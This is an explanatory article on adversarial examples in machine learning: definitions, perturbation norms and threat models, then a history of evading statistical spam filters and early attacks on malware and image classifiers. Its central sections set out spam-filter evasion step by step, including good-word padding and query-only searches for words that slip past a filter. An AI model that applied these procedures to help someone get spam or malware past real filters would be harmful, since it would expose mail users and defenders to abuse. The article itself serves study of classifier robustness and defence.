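# Adversarial examples: from spam that evades filters to imperceptible changes in images, sound and text

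## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it as before. One example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change too faint to see. Another is a spam email that gets past a filter because the sender padded it with innocent words. Researchers study such inputs partly because somebody might use them to get malware past a scanner or confuse a car's vision system about a road sign. They also want to learn how models interpret images, since a model that matches people on ordinary photographs but fails on one that no person would find difficult is presumably not doing what people do.

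### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. To a computer, a greyscale picture is a list of numbers, one brightness per pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (a common size in experiments) is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class. In the networks described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the last layer produces raw scores, called logits, and a function called softmax rescales them so that they add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The class with the highest score is the answer, so if "cat" gets 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "lorry" 0.1, the answer is "cat". An attacker would also pay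 attention to the other two scores, which an ordinary user can ignore.

Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the picture. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines it as the set of points where the scores of two classes are equal, fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0. Making the model err on a picture means moving its point across that boundary.

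The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input number, that shows which way to change the input. If the slope of the "cat" score at some pixel is −2, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.02. Training uses the same calculus, but it keeps the inputs fixed and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are. Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that an attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Anyone with the tools to train a network therefore has most of what they need to attack it.

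### The definition

Take an input x whose correct label is y, write f(x) for the classifier's answer, and let d be some measure of distance between inputs. An adversarial example is an input x′ that meets three conditions:

- d(x, x′) ≤ ε
- f(x′) ≠ y
- the correct label of x′ is still y

The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Nearly every paper states the first two conditions. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives them in this form. It also gives the usual method for an attacker who can see inside the model, which is to search for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest.

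Papers often leave the third condition unstated. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which tests a network meant to help tune CT scanners, writes it as h(x) = h(x′), where h is the judgement of a human observer. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge altered images, drops the norm and requires that people's most probable label be the same for x′ as for x. It also requires that the model classified x correctly, because otherwise an attacker could submit the unaltered image and claim a success. Some papers omit this last requirement and count any change in the model's answer.

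*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) sets no fixed budget and defines an adversarial example by the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The size of that perturbation is the distance from x to the decision boundary. With a fixed budget, robustness is measured by how badly the model does, on average over many inputs, under the worst perturbation within ε. Without one, it is measured by the average distance to the nearest error. Computing either measure exactly is usually infeasible because it would mean searching every allowed change to every input, so researchers run the strongest attack they have instead. A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists for that input, while a failed one leaves open whether a better attack would have found one.

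### Measuring the size of a change

The distance d is usually a norm of the perturbation. Three are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance (square the changes, add them, take the root), and the ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed at all. Here are three alterations of a four-pixel greyscale image whose brightnesses are (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8):

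| Altered image | Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8) | (0, +0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (+0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the change in the top row, which alters every pixel slightly. An ℓ0 budget of 1 allows only the change in the middle row, which alters a single pixel by a large amount. The choice of norm therefore determines which kinds of tampering are considered, and a budget can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. In an example with real photographs, Carlini and Wagner got a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. With the usual 256 brightness levels, that is an ℓ∞ change of 1/255, or about 0.004.

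### What "small" stands in for

The correct answer must stay the same, but nobody can write that condition as a formula. Anyone who could would already have a perfect classifier. The definition therefore uses a budget, with a small distance standing in for an unchanged answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that this assumes small changes, under the chosen measure, leave the true class unchanged.

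These norms only roughly measure how noticeable a change is. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large under any of these norms. Conversely, pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost untouched or badly damaged. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes both points and argues that most papers on defending against tiny perturbations had studied a toy game unrelated to any particular security problem. Carlini and colleagues (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers) grant that limits on these norms match real threats poorly. They reply that the setting is precise enough for careful work, and that a model which fails there will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. That seems right, but a model that withstands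 every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.03 may still fail on a slightly rotated picture.

What an alteration must preserve depends on the kind of data. In the standard image experiments, the altered image looks like the original. In a recording, listeners should either not hear the change or take it for slight background noise. Readers can see any change to a text's letters, so the text has to keep its meaning instead. A spam message must still sell its product, and for that it only needs to be readable. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes spammers misspelling words that give spam away and adding harmless ones. Malware must still do its damage, but it doesn't have to look or sound the same to a person, so the attacker can fill it with instructions that never execute.

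Imperceptible changes are thus one case among several. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. The viewers also want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate all of these changes as long as they can watch the fight. The researchers looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need a change that nobody could detect, and in 2018 they could not find a compelling one, though they allow that a subtle attack may work for longer before someone catches it.

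More recently, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) studied images of exercises altered to steer an AI model that a student consults towards a chosen wrong answer. The alterations were easily noticeable, with the altered images averaging 0.58 against the originals on a common index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Annotators saw both versions side by side without knowing which was which. Excluding cases where they were unsure, they judged that the two had the same answerable content 97.8% of the time.

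Researchers differ on how broadly they use the term. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one built from scratch, such as a mask that unlocks a stolen phone. Carlini and Wagner are stricter. They exclude sounds that a phone takes for a spoken command but people hear as noise, because these do not resemble any original input. The stricter definition is more common in work on neural networks, and it is the one that makes adversarial examples puzzling, since people expect a model to do badly on gibberish.

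### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a particular wrong answer t that the attacker has picked, so that f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, and some targets are harder than others (turning a cat into a dog is presumably easier than turning it into a lorry), so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes. The owner of a malware scanner, for example, mostly cares about one error, a malicious program that passes as harmless. The meaning of "targeted" varies across the literature, and Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular inputs or users, whatever the wrong answer is.

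Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or no access to it at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out standard terminology for the US standards agency NIST, places grey-box attacks in between, such as those by someone who knows a network's design but not its parameters. An attacker without gradients can send the model many queries and watch how the answers shift, or can train a surrogate model on similar data, build adversarial examples against it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

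Biggio and Roli think that the term "black-box" exaggerates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of what the model responds to. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program won't fool a scanner that classifies programs by what they do when they run. The white-box assumption overstates what many real attackers know, but Carlini and colleagues defend it as a standard for testing. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, so that a leak of its design doesn't defeat it.

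All of these attacks are forms of evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to inputs to trigger the error. Evasion requires no tampering with training, so it works on models trained on clean data.

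### Worst-case errors and ordinary ones

A model that is easily fooled by small adversarial perturbations can usually withstand random noise. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet50, a widely used image network, on photographs from ImageNet and found a small fooling perturbation for 94.2% of them. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable photograph, up to ten times as long (in ℓ2) as the adversarial one. The network misclassified only 2.5% of these photographs under any of the random perturbations. On images of 32 by 32 pixels, with networks that distinguished only two classes, random noise of up to twice the adversarial length fooled the model on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images, and noise of up to ten times the length fooled it on about 41%.

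Geometry explains much of this. Suppose the decision boundary near x is roughly flat. The shortest way across is perpendicular to it, and an attacker with the gradient can find that direction. A random step points mostly along the boundary. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of the step's length goes in any given direction, so a random step must be around √d times as long as the shortest one to cross. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388. Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds of this form for classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. They also covered an attacker who can search only some of the directions, chosen at random. With one direction in a hundred available, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see on a large photograph.

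Random testing is therefore a poor way to find this weakness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary who deliberately searches for one may find it quickly. If a strong adversary searches and finds nothing, that is good evidence that the failure will not happen by chance either. This is a reason to run attacks even on systems that nobody wants to harm.

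Adversarial examples also differ from the errors models make on unfamiliar data. A classifier trained only on daylight photographs may do badly at dusk, but no attacker chose those conditions, and adding evening photographs to the training set will probably help. Serban and colleagues note that the common techniques for coping with shifts such as a change in overall brightness do not help against adversarial examples. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss on data like the training data. Belyaeva and colleagues point out that this aim does not account for an opponent, so there is little reason to expect the resulting model to withstand one. Training on the attacker's inputs helps only up to a point. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker follows a fixed procedure, its outputs are just another kind of data, and a defender can learn to handle them. But an attacker who works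 from the model itself will start again from the retrained model and produce different examples.

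## Spammers and statistical filters, 2002 to 2006

Spammers were deliberately evading filters years before anyone looked for similar evasion in neural networks, though researchers disagree about whether the study of adversarial examples began with spam. Padding a spam message with innocent words is mathematically much simpler than altering an image, because the filters of the time did little more than add up one number per word.

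### How the filters scored a message

The first spam filters applied hand-written rules. Paul Graham, a programmer whose essays inspired several of the later statistical filters, spent about six months writing such rules. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he recalls that searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail, but that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch. Counting words worked better. Researchers had tried this in 1998. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham reports that one of their filters caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail, while his own caught 99.5% and wrongly flagged less than 0.03%.

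The method is naive Bayes. During training, the program counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. When a message arrives, the program treats its words as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their probabilities. (This is the naive part, since "credit" and "card" obviously go together.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), write in this form:

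log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

Each word's term in the sum is its log-odds, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The term before the sum reflects how much of all mail is spam. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter marks the message as spam. A trained filter therefore consists of one weight per word and a threshold.

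*Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002) gives the example of "cash" occurring in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate messages. Those rates are 20% and 0.6%, a ratio of about 33, so "cash" adds 3.5 (the natural logarithm of 33) to the total. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam subtracts 2.3. Two such words more than cancel "cash", even at the bottom of the message, where nobody will read them. Graham's own filter counted only the fifteen words with the most extreme weights and marked a message as spam if the resulting probability was above 0.9, which corresponds to a total of 2.2 on this scale.

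### Could spammers guess the innocent words?

Graham thought spammers could get past such a filter only by using fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. Dropping the incriminating words would spoil the sales pitch, since it is hard to sell a mortgage without mentioning rates or borrowing. Adding random words would not help, because most are neutral and no number of neutral words will outweigh "viagra". The words that count strongly towards innocence are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their work, and Graham argued that spammers had no way to find these out for each recipient. Plenty of his own legitimate mail mentioned the programming language Lisp and no spam did, so "Lisp" worked as a kind of password. He therefore wanted each user to have a filter trained on that user's own mail.

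One spam described in *A Plan for Spam* got past the filter because it happened to contain words typical of the recipient's legitimate mail. It advertised web hosting to someone who wrote about programming. Of its fifteen most extreme words, "guarantee", "prices" and "cgi" together added about 10 to its spam score. The other twelve, including "perl", "python" and "morris" (a friend's name), subtracted about 45.

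By August 2003 spammers were padding their messages with dictionary words and with passages from books and news stories. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam and that the padding had almost no effect. Disguised spellings made spam easier for the filter to catch. It gave "V1agra" a higher spam probability (0.9998, or about +8.5 in log-odds) than "Viagra" (0.9848, or about +4.2), because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate email. Graham warned that better padding might come.

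John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free filter POPFile, tested the argument and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, his 2006 review of the evidence, describes two attacks. The simpler one added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through, much as Graham would have predicted. The other would now be called a black-box attack with a surrogate model. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages with different random words to a single user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image whose download shows the sender that somebody has opened the message. He used this feedback to train his own filter, which revealed a small set of words that would get a spam through.

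Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a mailing list for Python programmers, pointed out that sending ten thousand messages is a lot of trouble to go to for one inbox. Peters, who worked on another free filter called SpamBayes, also noted how personal the discovered words were, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and guessed that Graham-Cumming had once stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. The feedback was also easy to cut off. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, welcomed a Windows update that stopped Outlook Express from automatically downloading images from strangers.

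There was also an easier way to find innocent words. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that about 40% of the uncommon words on web pages near his own email address were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). These words worked less well than the ones found through feedback, but spammers were already collecting addresses from such pages and could have collected the words along with them. This seems a fair answer to the claim that spammers had no way of finding such words. Peters had also, very rarely, seen spam sent as a reply to someone's post on a public mailing list, with the whole post quoted. Such spam gets past the filter, but a person who expects a real answer is unlikely to buy anything.

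Adding common English words to spam looked like another shortcut, since it required no research into the recipient. Later in 2004, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu padded one short spam with between 10 and 400 words, either from a dictionary or from a list of common words. They made 1,000 versions for each source and length and ran them through two filters. CRM114, which also uses sequences of words, caught every version, and common words tended to push its score further towards spam. SpamBayes did much worse, and training it on the original spam helped only a little. With 100 common words added, it accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate before that training and 735 after.

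The result puzzled people on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, in a thread titled *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Pitt objected that the test message had almost no headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route, although every real spam picks some up on its way. Epler (2004) looked up the 100 commonest English words in his own filter and found that some were very spammy and few were more than slightly innocent. Meyer (2004) repeated the experiment with common words and got even worse results at the shorter lengths. These are the numbers of versions, out of 1,000, that SpamBayes accepted as legitimate:

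| Words added | Dictionary words (Wittel and Wu) | Common words (Wittel and Wu) | Common words (Meyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 319 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 781 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 986 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 975 |

SpamBayes can also answer "unsure", and with 50 common words it did so for 984 of Wittel and Wu's 1,000 versions. Graham-Cumming's review generously counts this as getting past the filter. Meyer's unpadded message scored 0.93, while Wittel and Wu's had scored 1.0, so its score didn't have to fall as far. Meyer also thought the missing headers were significant. The experiment shows that padding can overwhelm the evidence in a very short message, but with one test spam it can't show how often padding would work on ordinary ones.

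### Filtering as a game

None of these experiments said what the best possible attack would be. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked it out by treating filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can change a spam x into another message A(x) but can't touch legitimate mail. Each player wants to maximise an average utility, a number that says how good an outcome is for that player. For Adversary it is

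U_A = Σ P(x, y) [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

where y is the message's true class, C(A(x)) is the filter's answer to the altered message, and W is the cost of the alterations. The sum runs over all messages, weighted by how probable they are. Classifier maximises a similar sum with its own utilities, minus the cost of measuring each feature of a message (negligible for email, but not for, say, counter-terrorism).

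In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units of utility for each spam delivered and lost 1 for each word added or replaced. The filter gained 1 for each message it classified correctly and lost 1 for each spam it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked, depending on the experiment. With a penalty of 10, the filter should therefore mark a message as spam only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed about 500 to 1.

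Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if every alteration is either impossible or costs one unit, but finding equilibria in general is infeasible. Ten words, each present or absent, give 1,024 possible messages and therefore 2 to the power of 1,024 possible filters. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, which spammers don't. The researchers therefore mostly studied one move by each side. The filter is first trained on data the spammer has not altered, the spammer responds as well as possible to that filter, and the filter's designer then responds as well as possible to the spammer.

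The spammer's move begins with gap(x), the amount by which a message's total log-odds exceeds the threshold. Changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ lowers the total by some amount ΔLO(i, x′ᵢ) and costs W(i, x′ᵢ). Let δ(i, x′ᵢ) be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest disguise is the solution to this integer program:

- minimise Σ W(i, x′ᵢ) δ(i, x′ᵢ)
- subject to Σ ΔLO(i, x′ᵢ) δ(i, x′ᵢ) ≥ gap(x)
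- with at most one new value for each feature

Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it if it costs less than a delivered spam is worth, and otherwise sends the message unaltered. Finding it exactly is NP-hard because the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value into a limited weight. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case, but rounding the log-odds to whole steps makes this one quick to solve in practice.

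If the spammer can only add words, and every word costs the same, there is no need to solve a knapsack problem. The spammer can simply start with the words that lower the spam score most. Suppose a message is 3.0 above the threshold, and the best available words are worth −1.5, −1.0 and −0.8. After the first two, the message is still 0.5 above the threshold. The third puts it 0.3 below, and the filter lets it through. At a cost of 1 per word, the disguise costs 3 and delivery is worth 20, so the spammer goes ahead. If longer words cost more, the word that lowers the score most may no longer be the best choice, and the spammer has to solve the knapsack problem again.

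The filter's reply rests on the fact that the spammer has changed only one of the probabilities in the calculation, the probability of seeing a particular message x′ given that it is spam. The new value is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly this one. Trying every possible original would take far too long, but a spammer who wants to change as little as possible never adds a word that isn't needed. The filter therefore only has to consider words whose removal would put the message back above the threshold. In the example, removing any one of the three added words raises the score from −0.3 to 1.2, 0.7 or 0.5, all above the threshold. The same reasoning protects some legitimate mail, because a message that looks like spam but could easily have been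 disguised probably didn't come from a spammer.

One of the two test collections was Ling-Spam, which has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filters missed this many of the 481 spams:

| What the spammer could do | Plain filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
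| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam past the plain filter. The adversary-aware filter caught almost all the spam that the added words had hidden, and it had no false positives, while the plain filter had two. It did no better on the 94 spams that the plain filter had missed before words were added, presumably because the spammer had no reason to alter them and so there were no changes to detect.

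The filter achieves these good results when its designer has correctly guessed how the spammer will behave. Both players know each other's costs and the trained weights, so the spammer is a white-box attacker, but one who never suspects that the filter has been adjusted. The designer assumes that the spammer makes exactly the optimal changes, that the training mail is free of tampering, and that changing a word directly never costs more than changing it by way of another word. Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to combine a spammer's complete knowledge of the filter with complete ignorance of the adjustment. In the example, a spammer who knew of the adjustment could get around it by adding a fourth word worth −1.5, which would take the message to −1.8. Removing any one of the added words would then leave the message below the threshold, so the filter would no longer count it as a disguised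 version of the original spam. Under the costs in the experiment, the fourth word would cost the spammer 1 out of a gain of 20.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran many rounds of the game in which spammers add words. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the real filter's outputs and attacked that model. The game never stabilized, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values. Words that suggest legitimate mail in one round are added to a lot of spam, so the next model no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail and the spammer stops using them. Once they have disappeared from spam, they suggest legitimate mail again, and the spammer adds them in the following round.

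### Evasion by queries alone

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker much less to work with, namely one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and the ability to submit further messages and see the verdicts. The attacker also has an ideal message x, the one with the best sales pitch, and pays for departing from it:

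cost(x′) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the weight given to changing feature i by one unit. The attacker tries to find the message with the lowest weighted total of changes that the filter accepts, or one with a total nearly as low, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is easier than reconstructing the whole filter, because the attacker needs only one such message.

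Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous, the attack goes like this:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted message. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature changed last must have some weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly on the decision boundary.
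3. From there, change each of the other features by itself until the verdict flips. The sooner it flips, the larger the feature's weight.

The attacker now knows the approximate ratios between all the weights. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the score must fall by 6. Changing a feature with weight 2 and a cost of 1 per unit achieves this at a total cost of 3, while changing a feature with weight 3 and a cost of 2 per unit brings the total to 4. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get within 1% of the lowest possible cost, or within any other margin above zero, with a polynomial number of queries.

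Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the attacker can't approach the boundary gradually. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. The attacker can still find a good approximation without knowing the weights, provided that all changes count equally, so that the goal is to minimize their number (the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation). Starting from the accepted message, the attacker undoes any difference from the ideal message that isn't needed to get past the filter, tries replacing every two differences with a single new one, and stops when neither step works. Lowd and Meek proved that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

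To see why, suppose that five changes would be enough but the search has stopped at eleven others. Removing any one of the eleven gets the message blocked, so the remaining ten don't lower the score enough, and the two weakest of those ten together provide less than a fifth of the required reduction. The best of the five provides at least a fifth. Replacing the two weak changes with that one would still get the message through, so the search can't have stopped at eleven.

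They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression, which has the same form but chooses its weights to separate the two classes as well as possible instead of computing them word by word. The attacker knew only 23,000 dictionary words out of almost 290,000 features. In the median successful run, disguising a spam took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, within 17% of the optimum in both cases, and no run exceeded the optimum by more than 50%. The main burden was the number of queries, with medians of 261,000 and 119,000. Using a list of the 1,000 most common words cut these to about 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. The attack failed at the start in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the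 maximum entropy runs, because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the filter's classification.

### Good words on Hotmail

A spammer can add the same list of good words to millions of messages, so there is no need to find the smallest change that would disguise each one. In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to measure how long such a list must be to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

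Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of the spam was already full of random words. Frequent English words did help, but it took about 850 or more of them. The best method that didn't query the filter was to pick words that were common in public texts but rare in a public archive of spam. With old Reuters news stories as the public texts, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes, and with posts from Usenet discussion groups, 149 were enough against maximum entropy.

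Attackers who could query the filter needed much shorter lists of words. The attacker first makes a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through counts as a good word. Another version of the attack needs more queries but also ranks the good words by testing which ones can offset spammy words.

| How the attacker finds words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
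|---|---|---|
| Public texts only | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

About 30 words were enough against either filter. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to make 100,000 queries to reach ten million inboxes, but not to reach a thousand.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to attack with queries, and nine words were enough to beat it. It gave some words very large weights. On a scale where −1 gets the median blocked spam through, the word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail was worth −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. After the filter was retrained with a stronger penalty on large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

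These experiments do not quite refute Graham. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all Hotmail users because they had too few labelled messages from each person to train personal filters. A spammer can open an account behind a shared filter and test messages on it, and a word list that gets past the filter will work on everyone who uses it. With personal filters, the spammer would have to repeat the search for each recipient, which would hardly be profitable if each search took 10,000 messages, as Graham-Cumming's did. But large providers find a shared filter easier to run, and Graham had urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers off with one because the people who answer spam are probably the least likely to train their own.

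Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible sentences. It could give some wrong answers at random, but a spammer can repeat the queries and average the errors out. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the list of first-found good words cut the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. They then retrained both filters on mail that included padded spam, giving these new examples extra weight. Afterwards the same attack made almost no difference, and maximum entropy did as well as naive Bayes. (Retraining on incoming mail does open the door to poisoning, which Graham-Cumming judged real but either impractical or defeatable.)

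However, the spammer in this test kept using the old list. Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. A spammer with a test account needed only three or four thousand queries to build a new list by the method that took fewer queries, and could send many of those queries at once.

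## Gradient attacks on malware detectors and image classifiers, 2006 to 2014

The spam filters of the early 2000s added up one weight per word, so an innocent word that helped one message past a filter helped any other message just as much. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. In 2013 two groups of researchers separately showed that attackers could still fool such classifiers, after some years in which it was reasonable to hope they couldn't. One group attacked malware detectors and the other image classifiers, and both used the gradient to choose how to change the input.

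### Designing for an opponent

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) looked beyond spam in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their main example was an intrusion detector, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. They classified attacks by whether the attacker influences the training data, whether the attacker targets one particular input or any input that works, and whether the attack lets something harmful through or causes so many errors that the owner switches the system off.

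They analysed only one attack mathematically, a form of poisoning. Their detector accepts any point inside a sphere of fixed radius centred on the average of its training data, and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can move the sphere towards an intrusion by repeatedly adding points at the edge nearest to it. If the detector started with N ordinary points, moving the centre by D times the radius takes at least N(eᴰ − 1) attack points. With N = 1,000, moving it by one radius takes at least about 1,700 points, and moving it by three takes about 19,000.

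They proved no theorems about evasion, but they asked whether it becomes trivial for an attacker who knows everything about the system. They also saw a reason why it might not. Some classifiers map each input into an abstract space and draw the boundary there, so an attacker who knows the boundary may still be unable to work out which real input would land on the wrong side of it.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers for the worst case. Their imagined opponent deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero, much as a word may vanish from spam or a camera pixel may die. The classifier is linear, with weights w, and the correct answer y is +1 or −1. Ordinary training of this kind minimises the hinge loss, [1 − y w·x]₊, where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. An example therefore costs nothing once its score is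 on the correct side by at least 1. Deleting feature j removes its contribution, y wⱼxⱼ, so the worst deletion removes the K largest contributions. If s is their sum, the loss becomes

[1 − y w·x + s]₊

Suppose four words contribute 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to a correct verdict. Deleting the first word lowers the total from 1.8 to 0.6, and the loss is 0.4. If the four words contribute 0.45 each, the total is also 1.8, but deleting one leaves 1.35 and the loss is zero. Training against deletion therefore spreads the weight over many features, which fits Lowd and Meek's finding that a filter with a few very large weights was easy to beat.

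Globerson and Roweis compared this method with an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They used pairs of handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit, and two collections of email, with 50 training messages. As features were removed from the test data, the new method's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's. On one author's own email, the advantage lasted until about 20 of the 185 words were removed. But the digit tests removed pixels at random, so those results are weak evidence about an opponent who picks the most damaging pixels. The researchers also illustrated the worst case by deleting the 50 pixels that made a 5 look most like a 3, and a person might misread the altered digit too.

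### Malicious PDFs

Malware let researchers study a more realistic attacker. A malicious PDF exploits a bug in the program that opens it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) reports that PDFs were the most dangerous type of document for carrying malware from 2010 to 2014, after which Office documents took over. A PDF consists mostly of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and a table of their locations. Keywords such as /JavaScript and /OpenAction indicate what an object does. No single keyword proves that a file is malicious, since harmless documents also contain scripts, but a classifier can learn from how often each keyword occurs.

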